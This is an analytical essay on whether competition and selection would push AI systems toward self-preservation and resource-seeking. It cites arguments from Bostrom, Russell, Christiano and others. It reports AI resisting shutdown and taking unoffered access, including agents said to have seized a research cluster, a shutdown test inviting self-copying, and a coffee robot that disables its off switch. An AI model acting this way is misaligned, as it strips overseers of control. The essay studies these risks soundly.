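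They also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and Müller and colleagues think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Some users will select for virality or getting past filters. Boudry counters that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. This argument is weaker if instrumental convergence is even partly right, because agents that are good at getting money and access would then suit buyers with very different purposes.

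The most troubling argument in the PNAS paper is that an imperfect method of removing evolving AI could favor the agents that evade it, just as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. In the growth example, suppose people retire a tenth of the grasping agents they can detect each period, but one grasping agent in 100 is undetectable and passes this trait on. The detectable ones die out. The undetectable ones start as one agent in 10,000, keep growing at 10%, and reach half the population after about 198 periods, twice as long as grasping agents would take without retirement.

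Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Well-behaved AI would help hunt down feral AI. This seems reasonable as long as the defenders are about as capable as the feral AI and can update as fast.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) begin with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They add that breeding itself can go wrong, because testers see what a complex system does but not how it works inside, and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or spread by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede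 that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but say the abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible.

Boudry objects that precaution also has victims, such as the people who died from air pollution because their countries burned fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. Dog breeders judged animals by their outward behaviour for millennia, but a dog's temperament doesn't depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. A model that suspects a test, as several did in the UK AI Security Institute's study, may behave better than it otherwise would.

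On policy the two sides are not far apart, since Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. A ban requires some way of telling when a system has become evolvable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the same journal, propose checking for five things:

- the system can create new copies or instances of itself
- its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
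- something introduces variation, such as rewriting or further training
- some pressure, such as market performance, favours certain variants
- the system has access to an environment, for example through a browser or a cloud account

The British test agents that left accounts and instructions behind for later agents had access to an environment and a crude form of persistence. But the institute started every run itself, and it didn't choose which agents to run next by how well earlier ones had done. So although the agents were dangerous, they weren't a population under selection. Evaluators using Rana and Singh's checklist would catch an agent that adds the missing conditions, even if each one looks harmless on its own.

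### Selection without selfishness

In their 2026 paper *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, published in *Philosophy of Science*, Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao share the worry that AI could evolve in uncontrolled ways, but they disagree with Hendrycks about the source of the danger. In an experiment from October 2026, selection caused harm with no selfish agent involved.

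In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

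The experimenters then varied the rules. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right four times out of five to break even. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. An agent writing 309 tokens a round lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The model that reworded the prompts had instructions to vary them but no information about the market.

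There was also a neutral condition without payments, in which two agents chosen at random disappeared each round and randomly chosen parents supplied the replacements. This showed what the rewording would do by itself. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
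| Charge for output | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for output, nine answers in ten were wrong by the end, though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. This model calculates better when it writes out its steps, and across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and answer length had a correlation of 0.82. Selecting for short answers therefore removed the written steps and lowered accuracy. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder.

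The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory, received no feedback, and never learned that there was a market or that they could go bankrupt. Ying and colleagues' bidders, by contrast, knew they were competing and rewrote their own instructions. The neutral condition also strengthens the result. Rewording alone seemed to push the prompts towards longer and more accurate work, though not to a statistically significant degree, and the charge for output had to overcome that trend. The evidence is less clear for the longer answers in the market with fines, which did not differ significantly from those in the neutral condition.

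Pilgrim and colleagues say the outcome resembles selfish behaviour as Hendrycks describes it, since the agents that spread were those that gave useless answers cheaply. The result is almost no evidence about whether competition favours seeking power, because the agents could only submit a number. They couldn't enlarge a budget, sabotage a rival or resist removal, so selection couldn't have favoured agents that did. If anything, the survivors did less, and an agent that spent tokens on a scheme would have gone bankrupt sooner in that market unless the scheme brought in more than it cost. An experiment on power would have to let agents acquire something, such as a larger share of the problems or control over payments, and then check whether those that took it left more descendants.

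The experiment weakens the reassurance that people are doing the selecting. The experimenters wrote every rule, as a breeder would, and still got a trait they hadn't selected for, because they had put a price on something correlated with it. The experiment also shows a limit to Harris's remedy. A token count is objective and agents can't improve it through flattery, but it doesn't measure what a customer of an arithmetic service wants. In a real market, customers who checked the answers would presumably leave. The risk is greater for work that is hard to check, such as legal research or long-range forecasts. Pilgrim and colleagues used a single model and a deliberately simple task, and they did not test a market that charged for both errors and length.

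Selection can also favour cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes studied this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), using a repeated donor game in which a player can give something up so that another gains more than the giver loses. After each of ten generations, the best-performing half of the agents survived, and new agents formed their strategies with advice from the survivors. Pilgrim and colleagues report that cooperation increased among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o.

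Unlike the arithmetic agents, these agents knew the rules and could plan, and there was no neutral condition. The trends may therefore come partly from how each model turns advice into a new strategy, as Vallinder and Hughes note. Even so, one population became more generous and another less generous under the same game and the same survival rule. The difference must lie in the models, so what developers build into a model before it enters a market can affect what the market then selects.

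## Can an AI's goals be set independently of competition?

If developers can build dispositions into a model before it meets any competitor, they might also be able to choose its goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, a developer could in principle combine high intelligence with almost any final goal, including one that excludes ambition. In practice, the developer also has to instill that goal, and it has to persist through long tasks, unfamiliar situations and competition with rivals.

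### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use this skill for any purpose, so planning better doesn't by itself give it a new purpose. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It could become a superb planner without gaining any other final goal.

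Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent would not necessarily work out what is worth wanting and then want it. His first argument comes from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. But his thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. An agent might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan brilliantly but be unable to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational, but the man could still be very good at acting on it, for example by scheduling all his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

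Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis concerns which goals are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

People use the orthogonality thesis both to reassure and to warn. If intelligence doesn't bring ambition or decency with it, a highly intelligent machine could have modest aims or terrible ones. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who warn about AI of defending the modest claim that intelligence and bad goals can go together, while relying on the much stronger claim that intelligence and motivation will be almost unrelated, which would make alignment extremely unlikely.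 The same objection applies to anyone who concludes that AI will be harmless because it could have modest aims.

### Intelligence without ambition

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." Humans combine reasoning with a taste for dominating rivals, he wrote, because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. He argued that a designed system could "just as easily" resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat. He compared the fear of an AI takeover to a fear that jet planes will start carrying off cattle because they fly better than eagles.

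The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made a similar case in their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argue that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. They point out that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. They also argue that AI never needed a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection.

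These are good arguments against the idea that a clever machine must have an urge to rule, but Omohundro and Bostrom didn't rely on such an urge. Bostrom thinks an AI could have less human-like motives than a space alien, because an alien would have evolved and would probably care about food and injury. In the convergence argument, an AI protects itself in order to achieve some other goal, so an elephant's temperament is irrelevant to the argument.

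Pinker's second argument does address this question. Suppose people tell an AI to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level, and it floods a town to do so. Pinker thinks this story is self-refuting because it assumes engineers brilliant enough to build such a machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. It also assumes that a genius machine would misunderstand a simple request. He considers understanding what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals to be part of intelligence.

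This argument is hard to reconcile with the first, because if wanting is separate from thinking, the AI could understand what the dam's owners meant and still pursue something else. Anthropic's Mythos 5 often answered correctly that an attack on a software project would harm outsiders, and then continued the attack. Pinker also wrote in 2018 that no program had made a move towards taking over the laboratory, but in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing took full control of one of the company's research clusters.

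### Fetching the coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell challenged Zador and LeCun in an online exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best policy for fetching coffee is to press the button, even though nobody gave the robot hatred or a survival instinct.

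Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off first. Leaving the person alone is worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot presses it.

LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards, just as only a foolish carmaker would leave out brakes. If the designer subtracts 0.05 for harming a person, pressing the button is worth only 0.95, so the robot leaves the person alone. If the risk of being switched off is 10%, though, leaving the person alone is worth only 0.90, so the robot presses the button. A penalty of 100 would prevent this. But if the robot could instead lock the kitchen door so that nobody could reach the switch, it would harm no one, incur no penalty and be sure of delivering the coffee.

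In an exchange with Russell, Zador argued that killing people would rarely be the best plan, because they might retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes people are trying to avoid.

LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This doesn't apply to a task that never finishes, such as keeping a factory supplied.

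LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook's decision to stop choosing content to maximise clicks. LeCun said it showed that people can correct a bad objective, while Russell took it as proof that a large company had given a powerful system the wrong objective. Both were right, so the danger depends partly on how much harm a system can do before somebody corrects it. Another participant, Richard Mallah, brought in competition indirectly, arguing that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that people have strong incentives to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

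The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suggested that the real disagreement might be about acceptable risk. LeCun and Zador seemed content with a 99.9% chance that people could give AI the right values, but Russell did not.

### Two kinds of goal

Boudry thinks the word "goal" misleads people. An animal has a bundle of drives, all tied to staying alive, that it keeps in every context and can't negotiate away, while a program has a narrow target that depends on the context and involves no sense of self. In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, he points out that no chess program resists a reboot when it is one move from checkmate.

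But a chess program has no moves that could affect its power supply, and its calculations don't represent a reboot. Omohundro's chess robot differs in both respects. A purchasing agent that reads company email is closer to the robot, because it can learn about its own replacement and do something about it.

Boudry recommends giving AI only conditional, time-limited goals, such as optimising something "only while you are running" and always subject to new instructions. He also suggests setting the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way. This penalty only partly solves the problem with the coffee robot. If someone reaches for the switch, the robot gets no reward for allowing the shutdown, because the coffee never arrives, and none for resisting, so it has no reason to prefer either. But it still has a reason to keep anyone from reaching for the switch, perhaps by hiding a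 mistake. To remove that reason, the penalty would have to cover such behaviour too, and someone would have to notice it.

A test cited by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton shows how much depends on the goal an AI is given. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that a chatbot was instructed to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. A company email told it that it was about to be shut down because the company no longer wanted to promote renewable energy, and explained how it might copy itself to a new server. Hinton concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". When the magazine asked whether Anthropic's Claude has a survival instinct, he argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals would recognise survival as one.

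That defence is the convergence argument, which doesn't depend on anything like a human wish to live. The test also gave the chatbot the kind of unlimited goal that Boudry says no designer should give an AI, so it can't show how an agent with a modest task would behave. The July 2026 incidents are more informative because those agents had tasks with a definite end and still took access nobody had offered them.

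Commercial demand makes narrow targets harder to keep. Carlsmith expects companies to want AI that can run a business or complete a week-long project, and a reader commenting on Boudry's essay estimated that the length of task agents can handle doubles about every seven months. An agent that manages battery supplies for a year must remember its contracts, keep its passwords working and recover from interruptions. Customers pay for that persistence. Persistence is compatible with obedience, since a human employee can work hard on a long project and still leave when the contract ends. But the agent has to learn both to keep the project going through a power cut and to stop when its owner cancels it, and meeting the demand for long tasks does not teach it to tell these situations apart.

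Owners of AI still have an interest in whether it obeys them when they compete with rivals. Boudry and Friederich argue that even hostile states would not want AI that pursues its own desires and refuses orders, though they might want robots that kill on command. This interest gives developers a reason to aim for obedience but doesn't ensure that they achieve it.

### Many services and no lasting agent

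Perhaps nobody needs to build a single agent that runs for a year. The engineer Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, describes "compound AI systems" made of dozens of specialised models. Each model starts when needed, does a short task and stops, "with no persistent, unified entity". In the bicycle company, one model might forecast demand, another compare suppliers' offers and a third draft an order for a person to sign. None of them would have a year-long goal that a shutdown could interrupt.

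Of the reassuring scenarios, a system whose components don't plan far ahead is the most direct answer to the convergence argument, because the argument depends on long-term planning. Such components would have little use for future money or influence. They would also be easier to test separately.

However, short-lived components can pursue a lasting goal if they pass it on. Bostrom anticipated this in 2012, suggesting that a population of advanced software agents might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. In such a population, it might make more sense to track a goal as it passes between programs than to track any individual program. The agents at OpenAI passed goals along through their shared message board, and those in the British exercise did so through instructions they left behind. A system built on Drexler's plan would therefore also have to control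 what its components can leave for one another.

Customers may not want such loose arrangements either. In the experiments with shared computing budgets, groups of agents did better when Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent. A company that wants better results has a reason to put one component in charge, and that component would need access to the whole task and a memory of it.

Séb Krier of Google makes a related criticism of *Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. He objects that it assumes any advanced AI will be "a unitary entity with drives of its own". The forecasters replied that they expect many AIs with different goals, and that describing AI as having motives helps predict what it does. Boudry thinks this misses the point, because Krier was asking whether even one AI has goals coherent enough to make it a single agent. Prediction is still a reasonable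 test of that coherence. If an agent takes credentials in many different settings and keeps them for later use, describing it as wanting access will predict its behaviour well, whatever its architecture. The description will predict poorly if the agent's behaviour changes with every rewording of the prompt.

### Land's reversal

The philosopher Nick Land rejects the idea that goals and intelligence are independent. In passages quoted by Pollack in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land holds that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", and that nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating instrumental ones. On this view, drives such as self-preservation and the acquisition of resources eventually displace every other goal instead of serving it, and the greatest of these drives is to become more intelligent. If Land is right, developers can choose an AI's goals only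 temporarily.

Land's claim about origins is plausible. Love and loyalty may well have evolved because they helped people's ancestors reproduce. But people now value them for their own sake, sometimes at the cost of having children. A final goal that began as a means is still a final goal, so its origin doesn't show that it is unreal or that it will disappear. Pollack accepts that Land's account of nature may be true, but calls the claim that no other purposes could exist a statement of faith.

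*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, gives Land's view a more testable form. It grants that a brilliant AI devoted to making paperclips is logically possible and that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, but it argues that such an AI should eventually lose to rivals that care only about becoming more capable. The paperclip maker has to use resources to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, to resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive, and to defend itself against those rivals.

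Whether a paperclip maker loses to agents that pursue only growth depends on how much making paperclips slows its growth. Suppose one agent in 100 puts everything into growth and grows by 10% a period, while the others put a little into paperclips and grow by 9.9%. The pure growers would need about 5,050 periods to make up half the population. A patient paperclip maker might grow nearly as fast as an agent that valued growth for its own sake, because it could put off making paperclips until it had no rivals left. Selection would then hardly distinguish the two.

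The essay concedes that an AI with a trivial goal might win once and then prevent any further competition, but argues that keeping that position would still take great intelligence. That is probably true, but the AI could use this intelligence to protect its trivial goal. A reader also objected that ants are enormously successful without being clever. If agents are easy to copy, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing ones might outcompete a few brilliant ones.

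Human history only partly supports the essay. Curiosity about the next valley has grown into space exploration, as the essay says. Contraception and monasteries, which it also cites, do show that people have escaped evolution's original targets, but a monk who gives up property and family has hardly moved towards acquiring more resources.

Land's view is most convincing for a population of AI systems that nobody controls, in which competition lasts a very long time and every other goal slows growth. These conditions roughly match the ecosystem scenario, where Boudry also expects dangerous drives to evolve. Under other conditions, competition can favor different goals. Bostrom points out that an agent might deliberately adopt keeping its promises as a final goal if potential partners could inspect its goals, because they would then trust it enough to make deals. In that case, competition would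 make the agent more honest by changing its final goals.

### Teaching a model what AI does

Developers today can only try to shape an AI's goals through training, whatever is possible in principle. They first train a language model on vast amounts of text (pretraining), then on examples of how an assistant should respond (post-training). The pretraining text includes a great deal about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on such material changes what a model chooses.

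They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added invented news stories, research papers, science fiction and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total, to the ordinary text. These documents showed AI behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

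The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The harmful action would always help with a wide range of goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, so the questions are a fairly direct test of instrumental drives. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. These are the results before post-training:

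| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, situations covered by the documents | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. They worked much better than removing the discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because many of the documents describe an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, whereas a model that has read nothing about such situations has no example to follow.

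The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Random guessing would produce the harmful action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance, and the bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. The drop from 45% to 31% after filtering is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI has some bad influence.

All four models then went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with bad examples unexpectedly behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has already learned to recognise it.

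The method also takes little training. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of the original training worked almost as well as using them throughout: after post-training, the models made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2%. Models trained on the good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

### How far the training carries over

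The textbook questions were new to the models but not very different from the others, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same two-option format. The models were too weak to use tools or carry out long tasks, so the researchers could test only which action they picked, not what they would have done. The two can differ, because models in the UK AI Security Institute's investigation often acted against their own stated judgement. Each full training run was expensive, so the researchers could not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

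Later training can also change the result. The model with good examples became slightly worse after post-training, in which the safety material mostly covered dangerous or abusive user requests rather than AI seeking power. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of unsafe material makes it misbehave much more broadly. However, Tice and colleagues found that the effect of the good examples survived some harmless further training.

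Competition could undo a developer's work through emergent misalignment. A company that buys a well-behaved model might train it further on whatever wins customers, as El and Zou did with sales pitches, and some of those pitches would be misleading. It is unknown whether the good examples would still influence the model after such training, because the models in *Alignment Pretraining* only answered questions and never had to compete.

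## Could an AI with benign goals keep up with its rivals?

Suppose a developer manages to give an AI benign goals, and the goals survive later training. The AI could still lose ground to systems that lack such goals, because an AI that pays for hospitals or refuses to cheat has less to invest than one that does neither. How much this matters depends on how much less it has to invest, how long the competition lasts, and whether it can put off acting on its benign goals.

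### The price of spending early

Imagine two groups of AI systems that run businesses and start out equally rich. Either group can grow by 20% a year if it reinvests all its income. The hoarders do this. The donors spend a tenth of their income on hospitals, so they grow by 18%. After t years, for every dollar the hoarders have, the donors have

(1.18/1.20)^t

This comes to 43 cents after 50 years, which leaves the donors with 30% of the total. The result is very sensitive to how much they spend:

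| Share of income the donors spend | Their share of all wealth after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| One hundredth | 48% | 46% | 42% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The donors' wealth still grows about 3,900-fold in 50 years, compared with 9,100-fold for the hoarders. The donors can keep running their hospitals unless both groups need something in fixed supply, such as land, or the hoarders use their lead to take what the donors have.

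The donors could also wait, reinvesting everything for 50 years to keep half of all wealth. The hospitals would lose spending worth about 436 times the donors' starting wealth, but the donors would end up richer by about 5,170 times that wealth, which they could then spend on hospitals. Patients who needed treatment in the meantime would get nothing. In year 50 the donors would have the same reason to wait another 50 years, so the plan only works if the competition eventually ends.

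### Copying a rival's strategy

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano generalized the idea of waiting in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which is important because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

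Strategy-stealing, a term from game theory, doesn't require spying on a rival. An aligned AI would look for ways to make money as competently as an unaligned one, but the money would go to a different beneficiary.

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. If people divide into 99 groups that each gather influence as effectively as the unaligned AI, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people keep 99% of the total. Christiano takes this argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, which is about games that divide a fixed total among the players.

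Taylor also proves that smaller coalitions have no such guarantee. Suppose 100 players each pick one of ten options, and those who picked the most popular option share a prize. If 51 of them secretly agree on a randomly chosen option, each of the other 49 has a one-in-ten chance of matching it, so the 51 can expect more than 90% of the prize. The symmetry therefore helps benign AI if it begins with most of the resources, but it may get much less than its share if it begins as a small minority.

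Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. They include these:

- People may be able to build highly capable AI without being able to align it. An AI that wants paperclips then helps only those who want paperclips.
- Values may drift from one generation to the next.
- Institutions with easily measured aims may be more effective than those with better ones.
- Humans are fragile, so an AI that doesn't need them can threaten to release an engineered plague.
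- A rival may manipulate the people whose wishes guide an aligned AI.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
- A group with 1% of the resources may threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half.
- An agent that doesn't mind risking the world can use dangerous strategies that a careful one would reject.
- People care about things besides their long-run influence, and spend resources on them.

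Christiano considers alignment the most important of these and still treats the assumption as a plausible default. The list seems to weaken the assumption more than he allows. Extortion is harder to copy than investment, because a threat to destroy the world isn't very credible from someone who wants it to survive. The 99% also need to survive long enough to use their advantage, and being able to launch the same attack doesn't help them if the unaligned AI attacks first and succeeds.

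The first agent to commit to a threat also has an advantage. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes agents that rush to commit to a course of action before thinking it through, because others then have to adapt to them. An AI that stops to ask what its owners would want could lose such a race, even if it were able to make the same commitment.

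Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objected in the comments that an AI which defers to people's short-term wishes will also inherit their mistakes. Christiano answered that the wish could be broad, such as making money while leaving the user in control of it. Dai replied with the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person may know that the AI is gaining better positions, but can't do the same without letting another AI choose the moves.

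Keeping an AI both obedient and competitive is a serious problem. If a bicycle company's AI purchasing agent asks its owner to approve each contract, it may lose to faster rivals, as Omohundro warned. The company could instead approve a year's strategy in advance, but it would then have fewer chances to notice that the agent's goals had gone wrong.

### Expand first, spend later

The researcher Carl Shulman made a related argument about space in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagines two civilizations that begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they can expand at nearly full speed and wait to create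 happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies.

The Locusts and the Eudaimonians both send out self-replicating probes, which have to carry enormous amounts of information about navigation and engineering. The Eudaimonians' instruction to create happy lives later might add a billionth to that information. Since a probe also needs fuel, engines and machinery, the instruction might slow its journey by only a trillionth. While the Locusts travel 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, far less than the delays that meteorites and uneven distances between stars would cause.

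In an infinite universe, even that handicap would eventually be decisive. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has an end. The Eudaimonians therefore also have a natural time to begin spending, unlike the donors in the business example.

Shulman thinks the instruction would survive the journey because computers can compare copies and correct errors far better than living cells. This reasoning applies to accidental changes, but not to a probe that deliberately redesigns its successors or a company that retrains its AI every few months.

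### Races that leave nothing over

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, had reached a much bleaker conclusion. In his model, colonists settle at "oases" such as stars, gather resources there and launch "seeds" towards new oases. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever arrives first. Colonists differ in their values and are free to act on them. Eventually, the only colonists left at the leading edge are those whose strategies give the highest sustainable average speed.

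Leaving out how crowded the oases are, the number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R/(C × A)

where R is the resources it has available for launching seeds, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. With 1,000 units of resources, a cost of 1 and an A of 100, a colony founds ten others. Its descendants could leave earlier, with only 100 units, and each would still found one colony on average. A line that does this pulls ahead of the rest. The edge is stable only when nobody can go faster and still replace themselves, which means that G has fallen to 1.

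At that point, colonies have no resources to spare. A colony that uses a tenth of its resources to make its inhabitants happy founds only 0.9 colonies on average. If its descendants do the same, after 20 generations its line has only 12% as many colonies at the edge as it began with. The line could make up the difference by staying longer at each oasis, but then it would fall behind.

Hanson and Shulman disagree less than this suggests. Commenting on Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that patient colonists could compete as aggressively as everyone else, then use an oasis for their own purposes once it was too far behind the frontier of colonization to affect the race. He thought this would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who has it.

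The sources differ more on how much time selection would have to shape settlers. Hanson's seeds travel fairly short distances, so there are many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that settlers who travel very long distances would pass through only a few generations, leaving less time for competitive pressure to shape them. However, the long-distance model it describes was not designed for speed, so competition might lead settlers to choose other strategies.

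Unlike Hanson's colonists, AI systems in an ordinary economy operate under courts that enforce property rights. A company that grows more slowly than its competitors can usually keep what it owns. Hanson's model applies better where AI systems compete for things nobody owns yet, or where an AI can take property without being punished.

### Goals that survive and goals that don't

An AI can keep its final goals through a long competition by waiting to act on them, as the orthogonality thesis would suggest. But while the competition lasts, AIs that plan to give their money away behave the same as AIs that plan to keep it. Both seek money, protect what they have, and put off anything that would slow them down. Competition can therefore make every survivor seek resources without changing its final goals.

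If a benign AI keeps up with its rivals by putting off its goals, people can't identify it by watching what it does. For the first 50 years, an AI that plans to build hospitals in year 50 will have the same accounts as one that will never build any. Their owners would have to trust the training or find a way to inspect the goals directly.

An AI can postpone a goal like building a hospital while it competes with its rivals, but a goal like not committing fraud limits what it can do from the start. Carlsmith discusses goals of the second kind in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal has fewer strategies available than one that doesn't. The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering or tyranny, in which case copying it would defeat the purpose of having better values.

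Carlsmith distinguishes between the work, the values that direct it, and what those values are meant to protect. A security guard may protect someone's children, for example, but the parents' values direct the work. Carlsmith expects AI to be better than people at almost all work in the long run. Human values could remain competitive if AI systems worked on their behalf, just as parents who hire a guard don't need to be good at fighting burglars.

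That arrangement still has two disadvantages. The first is the alignment tax, the performance, time or money given up to make a system safer or better aligned. The second comes from the values themselves and would remain even without an alignment tax. For example, a perfectly aligned AI would still have to spend money on hospitals if its owner wanted them.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried about what competition might eliminate. In one scenario, software minds hand more and more of their thinking over to efficient modules until none of them is conscious, although the economy is thriving. In another, beings that do nothing but work displace those that spend time on play, humour and art. Shulman's argument offers some hope, since even an unconscious business could carry instructions to create conscious lives later. But somebody would have to write those instructions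 before the last conscious owner was gone, and each new version of the business would have to keep them.

AIs also face pressure to drop benign goals. Carlsmith notes that an agent which doesn't care what its successors value needn't spend resources on preventing their values from drifting. This advantage will hardly matter if it is as small as Shulman's trillionth, but it will matter within a few decades if it resembles the donors' 2 percentage points of growth.

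### Agreements and their limits

Suppose the hoarders also want to build hospitals, and reinvest everything only because they're afraid of falling behind. If both groups agree to spend a tenth of their income, both grow by 18%, each keeps half of all wealth, and the hospitals open now. Each group would prefer this to a race in which neither spends anything. But each would gain an advantage by breaking the agreement, so they need some way to check each other's accounts or punish cheating. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help with such agreements, because everyone involved wants them to work.

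If the hoarders care only about growing, the donors have nothing to offer them. Carlsmith illustrates this with two rivals in a race to settle space. An AI that wants to make paperclips would gladly agree not to burn whole galaxies for a slightly faster journey, because it needs the galaxies for paperclips. A locust-like AI would refuse, because all it wants is to burn them to go faster. Carlsmith concedes that the locust-like AI is an extreme case, chosen because no agreement with it is possible, and that real competition may never produce such an agent.

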